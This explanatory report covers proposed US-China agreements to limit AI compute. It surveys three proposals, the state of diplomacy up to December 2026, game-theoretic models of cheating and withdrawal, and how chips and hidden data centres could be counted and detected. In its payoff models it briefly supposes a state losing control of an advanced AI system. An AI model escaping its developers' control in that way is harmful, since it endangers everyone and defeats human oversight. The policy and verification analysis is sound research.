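# Verification, Threats to Withdraw and Mutual Destruction of Data Centres in AI Compute Agreements

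## What an AI compute agreement is and where diplomacy stands

An AI compute agreement is a deal between rival states that limits how much computing power they use for artificial intelligence, or what they use it for, and lets each state check the other. In practice the rivals are the United States and China, where most of the leading AI developers work. As of early December 2026, no such agreement exists, and neither government has announced talks on one. Researchers have published detailed proposals. The two governments have held a formal dialogue on AI since September, but it has so far not covered such an agreement.

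"Compute" is the computing power that trains and runs AI systems. Specialised chips in large data centres supply most of it. Chips differ in speed, so analysts count them in H100-equivalents, named after a chip from the American company Nvidia. A newer chip that does three times the work of an H100 counts as three. Analysts measure training runs, in which an AI system learns from data, by the number of arithmetic operations they use, or FLOP. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak, so a thousand of them working at 40% of that rate would need about a month to complete a run of 10^24 FLOP.

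### Why chips are the thing to limit

AI progress comes from larger numbers of specialised chips and from better algorithms, the methods by which a system learns. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes restricting both. Chips are much easier to check because they are expensive physical objects and a frontier developer needs thousands of them, whereas a researcher can take a better algorithm across a border unnoticed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares chips with uranium in the nuclear age, when the states that secured the material could enforce rules about it and slow the spread of weapons.

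The supply chain also helps, because only a few companies can design AI chips, including Nvidia and China's Huawei, and only a few manufacturers can produce them, including TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a writer who contributed to one of the proposals below, suggests that governments could tell these firms to sell only to licensed customers and send inspectors to the factories to check that they do. Chips already sold are harder to trace, but most of them are in data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce. According to the interview summary in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, about 99% of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that a state could declare, meaning report and open to checking. That figure comes from supporters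 of an agreement and is separate from estimates of how much compute a determined state could hide.

Limiting chips does not, by itself, stop researchers from finding more efficient ways to train AI. A reader commenting on a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that if researchers go on publishing freely, somebody may find a learning method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware, which inspectors in the giant data centres would miss. The reader wanted legal restrictions on sharing such discoveries. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, replied that its plan does try to slow progress in algorithms, and that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Neither answer solves the problem. Astral Codex Ten concedes that once university-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, a deal between states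 that do not trust each other becomes impossible, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered machines. A chip limit will therefore work only for a time, and nobody knows how long.

### Why a state might fear a rival's progress

An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress that occurs when AI systems do the research that improves AI, with each better system speeding up work on the next. Scher and colleagues think this loop could produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Hendrycks and colleagues explain why a state might fear this happening in a rival's data centres. If the rival loses control of what it has built, every other state is in danger too. If it keeps control, it may gain weapons that upset the nuclear balance, such as a way to locate missile submarines or a defence that stops a retaliatory strike. At the extreme, it could hold what they call a strategic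 monopoly on power. An intelligence explosion could also make breakout time very short. Breakout time is the time a state needs to gain a decisive advantage after it starts to cheat on an agreement or leaves one. A government could act without being sure that any of this will happen, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s.

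### Three proposals

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage. It argues that any state making an aggressive bid for dominance in AI can already expect its rivals to disrupt the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The paper calls this condition Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

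In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft agreement to halt dangerous AI development. Researchers at the nonprofit think superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) could lead to human extinction. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban research towards superintelligence.

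*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, would slow AI development. The United States and China would move almost all their chips into data centres open to each other's inspectors, forbid intelligence explosions and raise the permitted level of AI together. In the scenario, this delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. If the deal broke down, each side could destroy the data centres the other had built since signing.

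Only the second and third are compute agreements in the full sense. The first does not require the states to sign anything, although the paper proposing it recommends some things a treaty might contain, such as openness about data centres and clear warnings of which acts would bring which response. It is relevant here because it describes what the two states might fall back on if they never agree, or if an agreement ends.

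The draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would cap training well below the scale already used for some existing models. Scher and colleagues, who wrote it, put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, four times the proposed ceiling. They chose a low number on purpose, since nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and a ceiling set too high could be disastrous. They accept that the halt would forgo useful AI and give up the American lead, and they write that the political will for it does not yet exist.

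Astral Codex Ten argues for a slowdown over a very long halt, because the agreement imposing the halt would probably lapse before the halt was due to end, as arms-control deals do. The race would then resume from where it left off, with little gained, so the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two. Scher and colleagues take the opposing view that nobody is close to knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and that the work may need decades. Much of the disagreement is about how hard that research will be.

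The slower path also has a drawback that affects every question about exit, which is that the world goes on building data centres under Plan A. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said that if the deal failed, the parties could resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the compute they would otherwise have had. This is a compute overhang, meaning compute built up during an agreement that a state could use to race as soon as the agreement ended. Plan A provides for destroying data centres because of this overhang.

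Plan A describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction. 80,000 Hours reports that its authors put the chance of the plan, or something like it, happening at 5 to 20%. They based this estimate on judgement rather than a model, and gave it in July 2026, before the two governments had held their first AI talks under President Trump.

### Two ways to break a deal and two ways to misjudge one

Cheating means breaking an agreement while claiming to keep it. In a compute agreement, the typical form would be a covert project, in which a state secretly develops AI on chips it never declared. Withdrawal means leaving the agreement openly, with or without the notice it requires.

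Cheating and withdrawal call for different defences. A state that cheats can use only the chips it has hidden, and the other side has to find them. A state that withdraws can openly use its whole declared stock in the race, including the overhang, and inspection cannot prevent that. A state is restrained from leaving by its fallback, meaning what it can expect once the agreement has ended (game theorists call this the outside option). The precedents that Astral Codex Ten cites broke down in public. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years before the United States withdrew. These agreements could have ended the same way even with perfect inspection.

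Inspectors can also make two kinds of mistake. They can raise a false alarm, when evidence points to a violation that did not happen, or they can miss a real violation. More sensitive detection usually means fewer missed violations but more false alarms, just as a more sensitive smoke detector misses fewer fires but goes off more often over burnt toast. Between two nuclear powers, a false alarm could itself cause the agreement to collapse if it led one to believe that the other had secretly begun an intelligence explosion.

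### Where the talks stand

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, written ahead of the 2026 talks, called this the only concrete understanding on AI that the two countries had reached. The Geneva talks did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

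Trump and Xi agreed at a summit in May 2026 to restart talks on AI. Expectations were low. In the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, the consultant Paul Triolo guessed that the first meeting might settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. Officials met shortly before Xi's state visit to Washington in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leading for the United States. The visit produced a communication channel for AI incidents and a standing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI.

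*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts. Where the Chinese statement uses "AI", the White House statement uses "Super Intelligence (SI)", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The term does not mean that the two governments are negotiating over superintelligence in the sense used by the three proposals.

The channel still exists mostly in name. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that nobody had said which incidents would justify using it. Nearly two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that public statements still did not cover who would staff it or what would follow an alert. Bessent has described it as a way for either side to warn the other promptly about a serious incident involving its own models. Nothing public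 suggests that it is also meant for raising a suspicion that the other side is running a covert project, which would be closer to an accusation.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the dialogue would also cover methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) says these exchanges came without any commitment to slow AI development. Trump had been even less receptive in September, when he was reluctant to add new guardrails because they might make the United States lose its lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

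The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination against the safety risks of AI and said that it must always remain under human control, according to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Xinhua account does not include this specific pledge. By 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

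None of these announcements contains a limit on compute, a count of chips or a right of inspection. The only restriction on compute between the two countries is unilateral, since American export controls keep the most advanced AI chips from Chinese buyers. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Washington tightened these controls just before the Shenzhen meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the disputes left unresolved there. In September the two leaders had confirmed plans for a fourth meeting in 2026, at an international summit in the United States, but it had not taken place by early December.

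## Working out what each state gains by staying, cheating or leaving

A state in a compute agreement has to weigh keeping the deal against breaking it, and what it gets from either depends on what the other state does. Game theorists describe this choice with four payoffs. R, the reward, is what each state gets when both comply. T, the temptation, is what a state gets by cheating on a partner who complies. P, the punishment, is what each gets in an open race, and S, the sucker's payoff, is what a state gets by complying alone.

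In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the highest payoff, followed by R, P and S. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. If the other complies, it gets T instead of R, and if the other races, it gets P instead of S. So both race and end up with P, although both would have preferred R.

A stag hunt differs only in that R is higher than T. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Each state does best by showing restraint if it expects the other to do so, and by racing if it expects a race, so either outcome can last.

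| | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| R: both restrain themselves | 3 | 5 |
| T: cheating on a partner who complies | 5 | 3 |
| P: open race | 1 | 1 |
| S: complying alone | 0 | 0 |

The numbers are only illustrations, but their order affects what an agreement has to do. In a stag hunt, inspectors mainly have to reassure each side that the other is complying. In a prisoner's dilemma, a state that knows its partner is complying still wants to cheat, so it has to lose something if it is caught.

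### Which beliefs produce which game

Whether R or T is higher depends mostly on how dangerous a government thinks advanced AI is. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay, works this out for superintelligence. If nobody builds it, each side gets zero. A state that builds it alone gains W if it keeps the system under control, but with probability p it loses control and both sides lose D. Cheating on a restrained rival is therefore worth (1 − p)W − pD. When p is above W/(W + D), this is negative and the game becomes a stag hunt. That threshold is 10% if the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 50% if it is equally bad.

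This formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a state whose rival is holding back is not about to lose. A Lowy Institute article focuses on the fear of losing and reaches a much gloomier conclusion. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe but race anyway, because each is more afraid of the other building it first. Tan's *The Suicide Region* gives a formal version of the argument.

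The two arguments are compatible. Fear of losing lowers S, so a state needs more confidence that the other will comply before it complies itself, but the game remains a stag hunt and does not become a prisoner's dilemma. With the stag-hunt numbers in the table, a state should comply if it thinks the other is at least one-third likely to do so. If S drops from 0 to −10, it needs to be 85% sure. Babic and Wong, who call the competition a stag hunt in Fortune (2026), raise a related concern that each state may overestimate the threat and escalate when communication breaks down.

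Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, add the size of the lead and uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that pauses and still wins causes none. In their model, two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest with little technical uncertainty both race if losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable. Above 8.9, each state would pause even if the other kept racing. Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, since neither state can then be confident that racing would succeed.

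A state that is far behind is harder to satisfy. In the same formulas, the cost at which it would join a mutual pause rises from 1.6 towards 4.2 as it falls further behind. Its racing creates danger only if it wins, which is unlikely, so the danger has little effect on its decision. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives a more general reason why a government might cheat even if it takes the risk seriously: the developer keeps most of the benefits, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone.

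### What repeated dealings add

An agreement runs for years, so a state that cheats today may be worse off later. Let d, the discount factor, be the value today of one unit of payoff in the next period. If a period is a year, a state with d = 0.9 values a gain next year at 90% of the same gain this year. Let q be the chance that inspectors detect cheating in any one period, and suppose that detection leads to a permanent race.

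A state that cheats for one period gains T − R immediately. With probability q, it then gets P instead of R in every later period, a loss worth d(R − P)/(1 − d) today. Complying is at least as good if the expected loss is no smaller than the gain:

q × d(R − P)/(1 − d) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − d gives the usual form:

dq(R − P) ≥ (1 − d)(T − R)

The same condition covers a state that plans to cheat until it is caught, because a cheater that is not caught in one period faces the same choice in the next.

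With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the condition becomes 1.8q ≥ 0.2, so q must be at least about 11%. Even inspection this weak is enough to deter cheating, because a cheater would last nine periods on average before getting caught but would risk losing 18 to gain 2 each time.

The required chance of detection depends heavily on patience. At d = 0.8 the inspectors need a 25% chance of detection per period, and at d = 0.5 they need certainty. A government that expects to lose office soon, or expects the agreement to collapse for some other reason, behaves as if d were low.

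The required detection rate of 11% also depends on the race being permanent, which is a strong assumption because both states would gain by signing again. If they return to restraint after five periods of racing, the required rate rises to 27%. And the calculation assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state. False alarms would start races between states that were both complying, which would make R less valuable.

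A state that withdraws openly does worse than a cheater in this version of the game. Staying is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total, while a permanent race is worth 10. A state would therefore withdraw openly only if its partner took about seven periods to respond.

### Why a decisive prize changes the result

This reasoning assumes that other states can still punish a cheater once they catch it. If a covert project could produce a decisive advantage, a state that succeeded before anyone caught it would escape punishment.

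Suppose that cheating wins a prize worth 100 with probability s before detection, and otherwise leads to the permanent race worth 10. Complying is still worth 30. Leaving aside any smaller gains along the way, a state complies if

100s + 10(1 − s) ≤ 30

This gives 90s ≤ 20, so s has to be below about 22%. Inspectors must therefore stop at least 78% of covert projects before they succeed. The size of the prize matters enormously:

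| Value of the prize | Highest chance of success at which a state still complies |
|---|---|
| 50 | 50% |
| 100 | 22% |
| 200 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 2% |

The monthly chance of detection that inspectors need to achieve depends on breakout time. If a covert project needs twelve months to succeed, a 12% chance of detection per month is enough to keep s below 22%. If it needs three months, the inspectors need 39%, and if it needs only one, 78%. An intelligence explosion would shorten breakout time, so it would strain an inspection system even if nobody became better at hiding chips.

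The danger of the technology, by contrast, makes cheating less attractive. If a successful project had a 15% chance of escaping control, and the cheater would then lose 100 instead of gaining 100, success would be worth 70 on average. The state would comply as long as s was below 33%.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests comparing possible agreements by how much the first state to defect would improve its chance of winning the race. This test is useful because it covers open withdrawal as well as cheating. The paper notes that states could defect suddenly from an agreement based on verification alone, which may make such an agreement look less stable.

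After a withdrawal, both states would race for the same prize. The value of 10 for this open race could reflect an even chance of winning 100 or losing 80. A state that thought its chance of winning was above 61% would value the race at more than 30 and do better by leaving openly, however good the inspectors were. If both states were that optimistic, both would want to leave, even though at least one must be overestimating its chances.

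### RAND's model of the race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) includes the prize for developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the game's payoffs from the start. Abraham, Kavner and Moon work at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and define AGI as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks of economic and military importance.

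Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace of development or an accelerated one that neglects safety. One of them is certain to build AGI. The country that builds it first receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first, but a country at the baseline pace facing an accelerating rival has a lower chance, x. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

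Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

If c is larger than the left side, caution by both countries is also stable. For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 30%. The head start is then worth 0.2 × 80 = 16, so there is a prisoner's dilemma if c is 10 but not if c is 20. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because once one country has accelerated, the other bears c whatever it does and can improve its chances by accelerating too.

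Abraham and colleagues then let the game repeat until AGI arrives, which happens with a fixed probability each round. In one version, if either country accelerates, both accelerate permanently, a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. Abraham and colleagues find that cooperation is easier to sustain when steady development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round.

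The algebra is simple if the interim returns are the same at either pace. The threat then works if the loss c is larger than the head start multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives before the other side responds. If c is 10 and the head start is worth 16, that chance has to stay below 62.5%. So the threat can hold countries to the baseline pace, even though a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma, because a cheater takes on the full risk of a careless race for only a brief advantage.

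Abraham and colleagues assume that the other country responds after one round. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, then by the same calculation the threat still works when cheating goes undetected for up to nine rounds.

This is encouraging for an agreement, but the model's assumptions are favourable to one. The countries agree about every payoff, and neither is ahead, so the model cannot show how large a lead would be safe. It also assumes that accelerating affects which country reaches AGI first, but not how soon AGI arrives. The model therefore fits a choice between careful and careless development better than it fits a halt.

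Repeated play does not always help, either. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, models a rivalry in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. The single-round game ends in mutual sabotage, and adding repeated play, decisive weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential risks that build up over time.

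### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, starts with one state ahead of another in AI. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps states use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building weapons. In the proposed deal, the leader shares some of its AI discoveries and the laggard stops its own research.

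Research is costly, and discoveries come at random. Each one has some chance of producing transformative AI, a breakthrough that ends the race. The winner then benefits in every later period and the loser is harmed. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both states. Under the deal, the leader hands over one older discovery for each new one, which keeps the gap constant. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both race from then on.

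The laggard gives up its chance of winning, but it gets technology without paying for research and faces fewer accidents. The leader can develop transformative AI without a rival racing it. Whether a deal works at a given gap between them depends on the value of ordinary discoveries made along the way. When that value is low, a laggard that is far enough behind will accept a deal or drop out. When it is somewhat higher, the laggard would keep racing however far behind it is, and a deal may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. In their worked example, a deal works at a gap of two discoveries. At a gap of one the laggard prefers to race, and at three or more the leader stops sharing because the laggard no longer threatens it.

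The threat of mutual defection has to restrain the leader as well as the laggard, so simply paying the laggard to stay out of the race can fail. Without shared technology, the gap grows until the leader can stop paying without setting off a serious race. The laggard can foresee this, so it may refuse the money at the start. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to the leader that its threat to re-enter the race stays credible.

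Higher stakes can help such a deal, although they have the opposite effect in the calculation with a decisive prize. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing the race from 4 to 1 in their example, no gap supported a deal. Their deal reserves the prize for the leader, who will give up more to protect it as its value rises. In the other calculation, both states have promised not to pursue the prize, so only a state that breaks the agreement can win it, and a larger prize makes cheating more tempting.

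They also test the deal with no monitoring of the laggard. It survives for some parameter values, particularly when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely and damaging, because the expected losses from secret research then outweigh its benefits. This result gives little reassurance about an agreement written when an intelligence explosion seems close.

Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Several states that could have built nuclear weapons within about a decade objected to a treaty that only restricted them, and the final text promised access to civilian nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager see this as an example of the Goldilocks effect, although they acknowledge that some historians deny the treaty was a bargain of this kind. The parallel with AI is also loose, since the nuclear powers already had the weapon, whereas China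 would have to let the United States reach transformative AI first. The United States would also have to share technology while it is restricting chip sales.

### How long a lead gives time to respond

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a situation closer to a compute agreement, in which both states pause and pay for monitoring. In the notation used here, the payoffs are T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. A state earns 2.5 if both comply and 3.2 if it advances covertly and is not caught in time. If it is caught in time, the result is a race worth 1. Cheating is no better than complying if the chance of timely detection is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

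Gan's threshold is far below the 78% needed with a prize of 100, because his cheater gains only 28% more than it would get from mutual restraint. At his threshold, 68% of covert advances would still succeed. Monitoring that makes cheating unattractive can therefore still leave the other state unsafe, and a government that fears a single successful breakout would want much more of it.

A longer lead gives the leader more time to detect cheating. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind but needs twelve months to catch up with a leader that has paused. This is because the follower makes most of its progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes. A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

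The follower's catch-up time also shrinks during the agreement if the states keep building data centres. With compute doubling every six months, it falls from twelve months to under six after two years, even though the visible gap has not changed. More monitoring can make up for this until it costs more than the states gain from the deal, which happens after about 19 months in Gan's main example. A freeze on compute would remove this problem. Plan A, which lets compute grow, would need monitoring to become cheaper or cooperation to become more valuable.

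### Whether states can know these payoffs

A government can probably rank some of its payoffs. Most would prefer mutual restraint to complying alone while a rival races. But the results above depend on the size of the payoffs as well as their order, and Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and strategic control. Small changes to such inputs matter. If the leader expects 55% of the control that results from an open race instead of 50%, the agreement Gan models lasts 11 months instead of 19.

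Believing that a race is dangerous can make the threat to race less believable, because a state will carry out the threat only if racing is better for it than continuing to comply alone (P must be higher than S). When Gan replaces his assumed risks with those of a scenario in which full-speed development has a 75% chance of catastrophe, the leader is at first too frightened of a race to restart development after catching a cheater. The threat becomes believable only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can then last only until month ten. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the threat is believable from the first day, but the states gain so little from restraint that the agreement fails almost immediately at the same monitoring cost.

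The value of the prize is at least as uncertain. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientist James Fearon doubts that AGI would let a state safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. The rival could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle weapons past a missile defence. If Fearon is right, the prize is worth much less than a strategic monopoly, and an agreement could survive with much weaker inspection.

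But governments will act on what they believe. Karl Mueller argues in the same collection that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible. Roussel and colleagues think official concern about losing control of AI has grown since 2023, and cite expert statements, opinion polls, the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. This is evidence that governments pay attention to the risk, but it doesn't show how they weigh a catastrophe against a victory, and much of it comes from Western countries.

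Washington and Beijing may also disagree about how high the risk is. The one that thinks it is high is then in a stag hunt, while the other is in a prisoner's dilemma. Inspection and penalties have to be strong enough to deter the state with more to gain by cheating. Asking each government for its payoffs would not reliably reveal them, because a state can improve its bargaining position by exaggerating how willing it is to race.

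A designer can still test a draft against a range of values, as in the table of prizes above. If the agreement holds only when the prize is worth 50 or less, it depends on both governments sharing Fearon's view. The designer has little influence over that belief, but more over how long a covert project would take and how likely inspectors are to find it first.

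## Counting chips and estimating what could be hidden

How long a covert project would take depends largely on how many chips it has. Nobody can count hidden chips directly, so the other side has to estimate their number by subtraction. It estimates how many chips a state has made or bought, then subtracts those that have worn out or gone abroad and those that inspectors find in declared data centres. The remainder could be hidden chips, or it could mean that the estimate of chips made or bought was too high.

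A small error in the estimate of a state's total chips becomes a large error in the estimate of its hidden chips. Suppose a state appears to own 10 million chips, give or take 5%. It declares 9.8 million, and inspectors find every one of them. The true total could be as high as 10.5 million, so the hidden stock could be anything from zero to 700,000. Better inspection of the declared sites would not narrow that range.

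### Where each kind of evidence goes wrong

Future chip production is easier to count than past production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that chip makers depend on very few suppliers: three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre, and the agreement could halt production at any factory they could not monitor. If that worked, a hidden stock could not grow after signing, and inspectors would only need to search for chips that already existed.

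Those older chips are harder to count, because sales records name the first buyer, who may not be the present owner. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, shows how large this error can be by estimating how much compute reached China in breach of American export controls. Indictments and press investigations point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, Epoch AI gives a median of 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China, and a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also estimates that the documented 300,000 is roughly a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies about 1.2 million from those sources. Adding the range for smuggled chips gives a Chinese total of about 1.5 million to 2.8 million, so smuggling alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of nearly two.

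An honest declaration from China would remove much of this uncertainty, since Beijing can question its own companies. But Beijing would have to admit to holding chips that American law barred from sale to China, so even a government that meant to comply would have a reason to understate its holdings. A draft agreement could reduce that problem by promising no penalty for any chip declared at the start.

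Inspectors can then check the declaration. In the simplest version, they visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests states could begin doing this immediately. Later chips might report their own location, which a verifier would confirm by timing their replies to servers in known places, but this needs better security than current chips have. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) adds visits to chip factories and AI developers, where inspectors would interview staff and audit documents. These measures make the count of declared chips more accurate but do little to find undeclared sites.

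To estimate how many chips could be hidden, a state needs intelligence from satellites, intercepted communications and informants, as well as public information. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, although its separate search for large data centres located only 15% of the total. They expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips, or 5% of the world's stock, unaccounted for before anyone uses secret sources or a right of inspection.

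### Destroying a share of the chips

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed a deal that needs much less inspection. Once AI reached some level of capability, the United States and China would each destroy a fixed share of their chips. Checking that a chip has been destroyed is much easier than checking, year after year, that a working chip is not helping to advance AI. Greenblatt thinks a well-run comprehensive deal would be better, because the chips would remain available for safety research and ordinary business. One critic made a similar point about the comparison with nuclear arms cuts, noting that even old AI chips have civilian uses, while surplus warheads have almost none.

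The two sides would still need to know how many chips there were to begin with. Greenblatt guesses that intelligence agencies could easily get within 5%, which he considers enough for a minimal version. He does not expect serious concealment until late, so normal business records should exist. Someone who replied to him doubted that either country's spies would do better than independent researchers in the next few years, and noted that Bloomberg and the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published estimates of Huawei's 2025 chip output that differ by 50%. China might also have good reason to distrust records of American production supplied by American manufacturers.

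How much this matters depends on how many chips the deal destroys. Take a state with 100 chips, of which the other side knows about 95. Destroying 90% of the known chips leaves 9.5, and the five that nobody counted bring the total to 14.5. So about 15% of the stock survives, roughly half as much again as the 10% that the deal intended. In general, if the deal destroys a share f of the known chips and a share u went uncounted, the surviving share is

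(1 − f) + uf

| Share to be destroyed | Intended to survive | Survives if 5% went uncounted | Survives if 20% went uncounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 60% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 28% |
| 99% | 1% | 6% | 21% |

Suppose a cheater hides 5% of its chips, and its rival starts with the same number and hides none. If both sides destroy half their declared chips, the cheater would have 5% more chips than its rival. If they destroy 99%, it would have about six times as many. Greenblatt's level of accuracy is therefore good enough for a moderate cut, but not for near-total destruction. The same arithmetic applies to a halt that switches off almost every declared chip.

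### What the verification studies conclude about undeclared sites

The surveys published in 2025 are fairly hopeful, mostly about data centres whose location is known. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, made deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still found that states could verify rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed special monitoring hardware. Cost does not look like the main obstacle. According to 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo's team expects the first monitoring hardware for Plan A to cost less than $10 billion and to add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

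Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) treat undeclared compute as a separate problem in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They want six largely independent layers of verification, so that a failure in one does not defeat the whole system. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure properties such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence.

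Baker and colleagues argue that each layer, fully developed, could verify compliance by itself. For detecting hidden sites, this is more plausible of the layers that rely on people. A sensor measures only the chips it is attached to, so the technical layers need a nearly complete record of where the chips went. Whistleblowers and informants can reveal a site that appears in no record, and programmes to encourage them could start soon. But Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The calculations about deterrence require a detection rate, which nobody can yet give for whistleblowers and informants.

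*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests that inspectors would be unlikely to find secret data centres by looking for them. It recommends tracking chips through the supply chain instead, partly because developers are getting better at training one system across several sites, each of which could be fairly small.

In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten asked how small a site each method could find. The eight sets of proposals they compared focused much more on controlling monitored chips than on finding unmonitored ones. In their analysis, satellites can identify most data centres above about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw around 10 megawatts and need conspicuous cooling equipment. Below that, the smaller a site is, the harder it is to tell from an ordinary commercial building. They say that if a state is actively concealing its work, nobody can rule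 out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide.

The lower figure is uncertain because it comes from one open study. In that study, image-recognition software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Intelligence agencies may do considerably better. But Koopmanschap and Barten leave out legal and political obstacles and do not examine how Washington and Beijing would check each other's enforcement.

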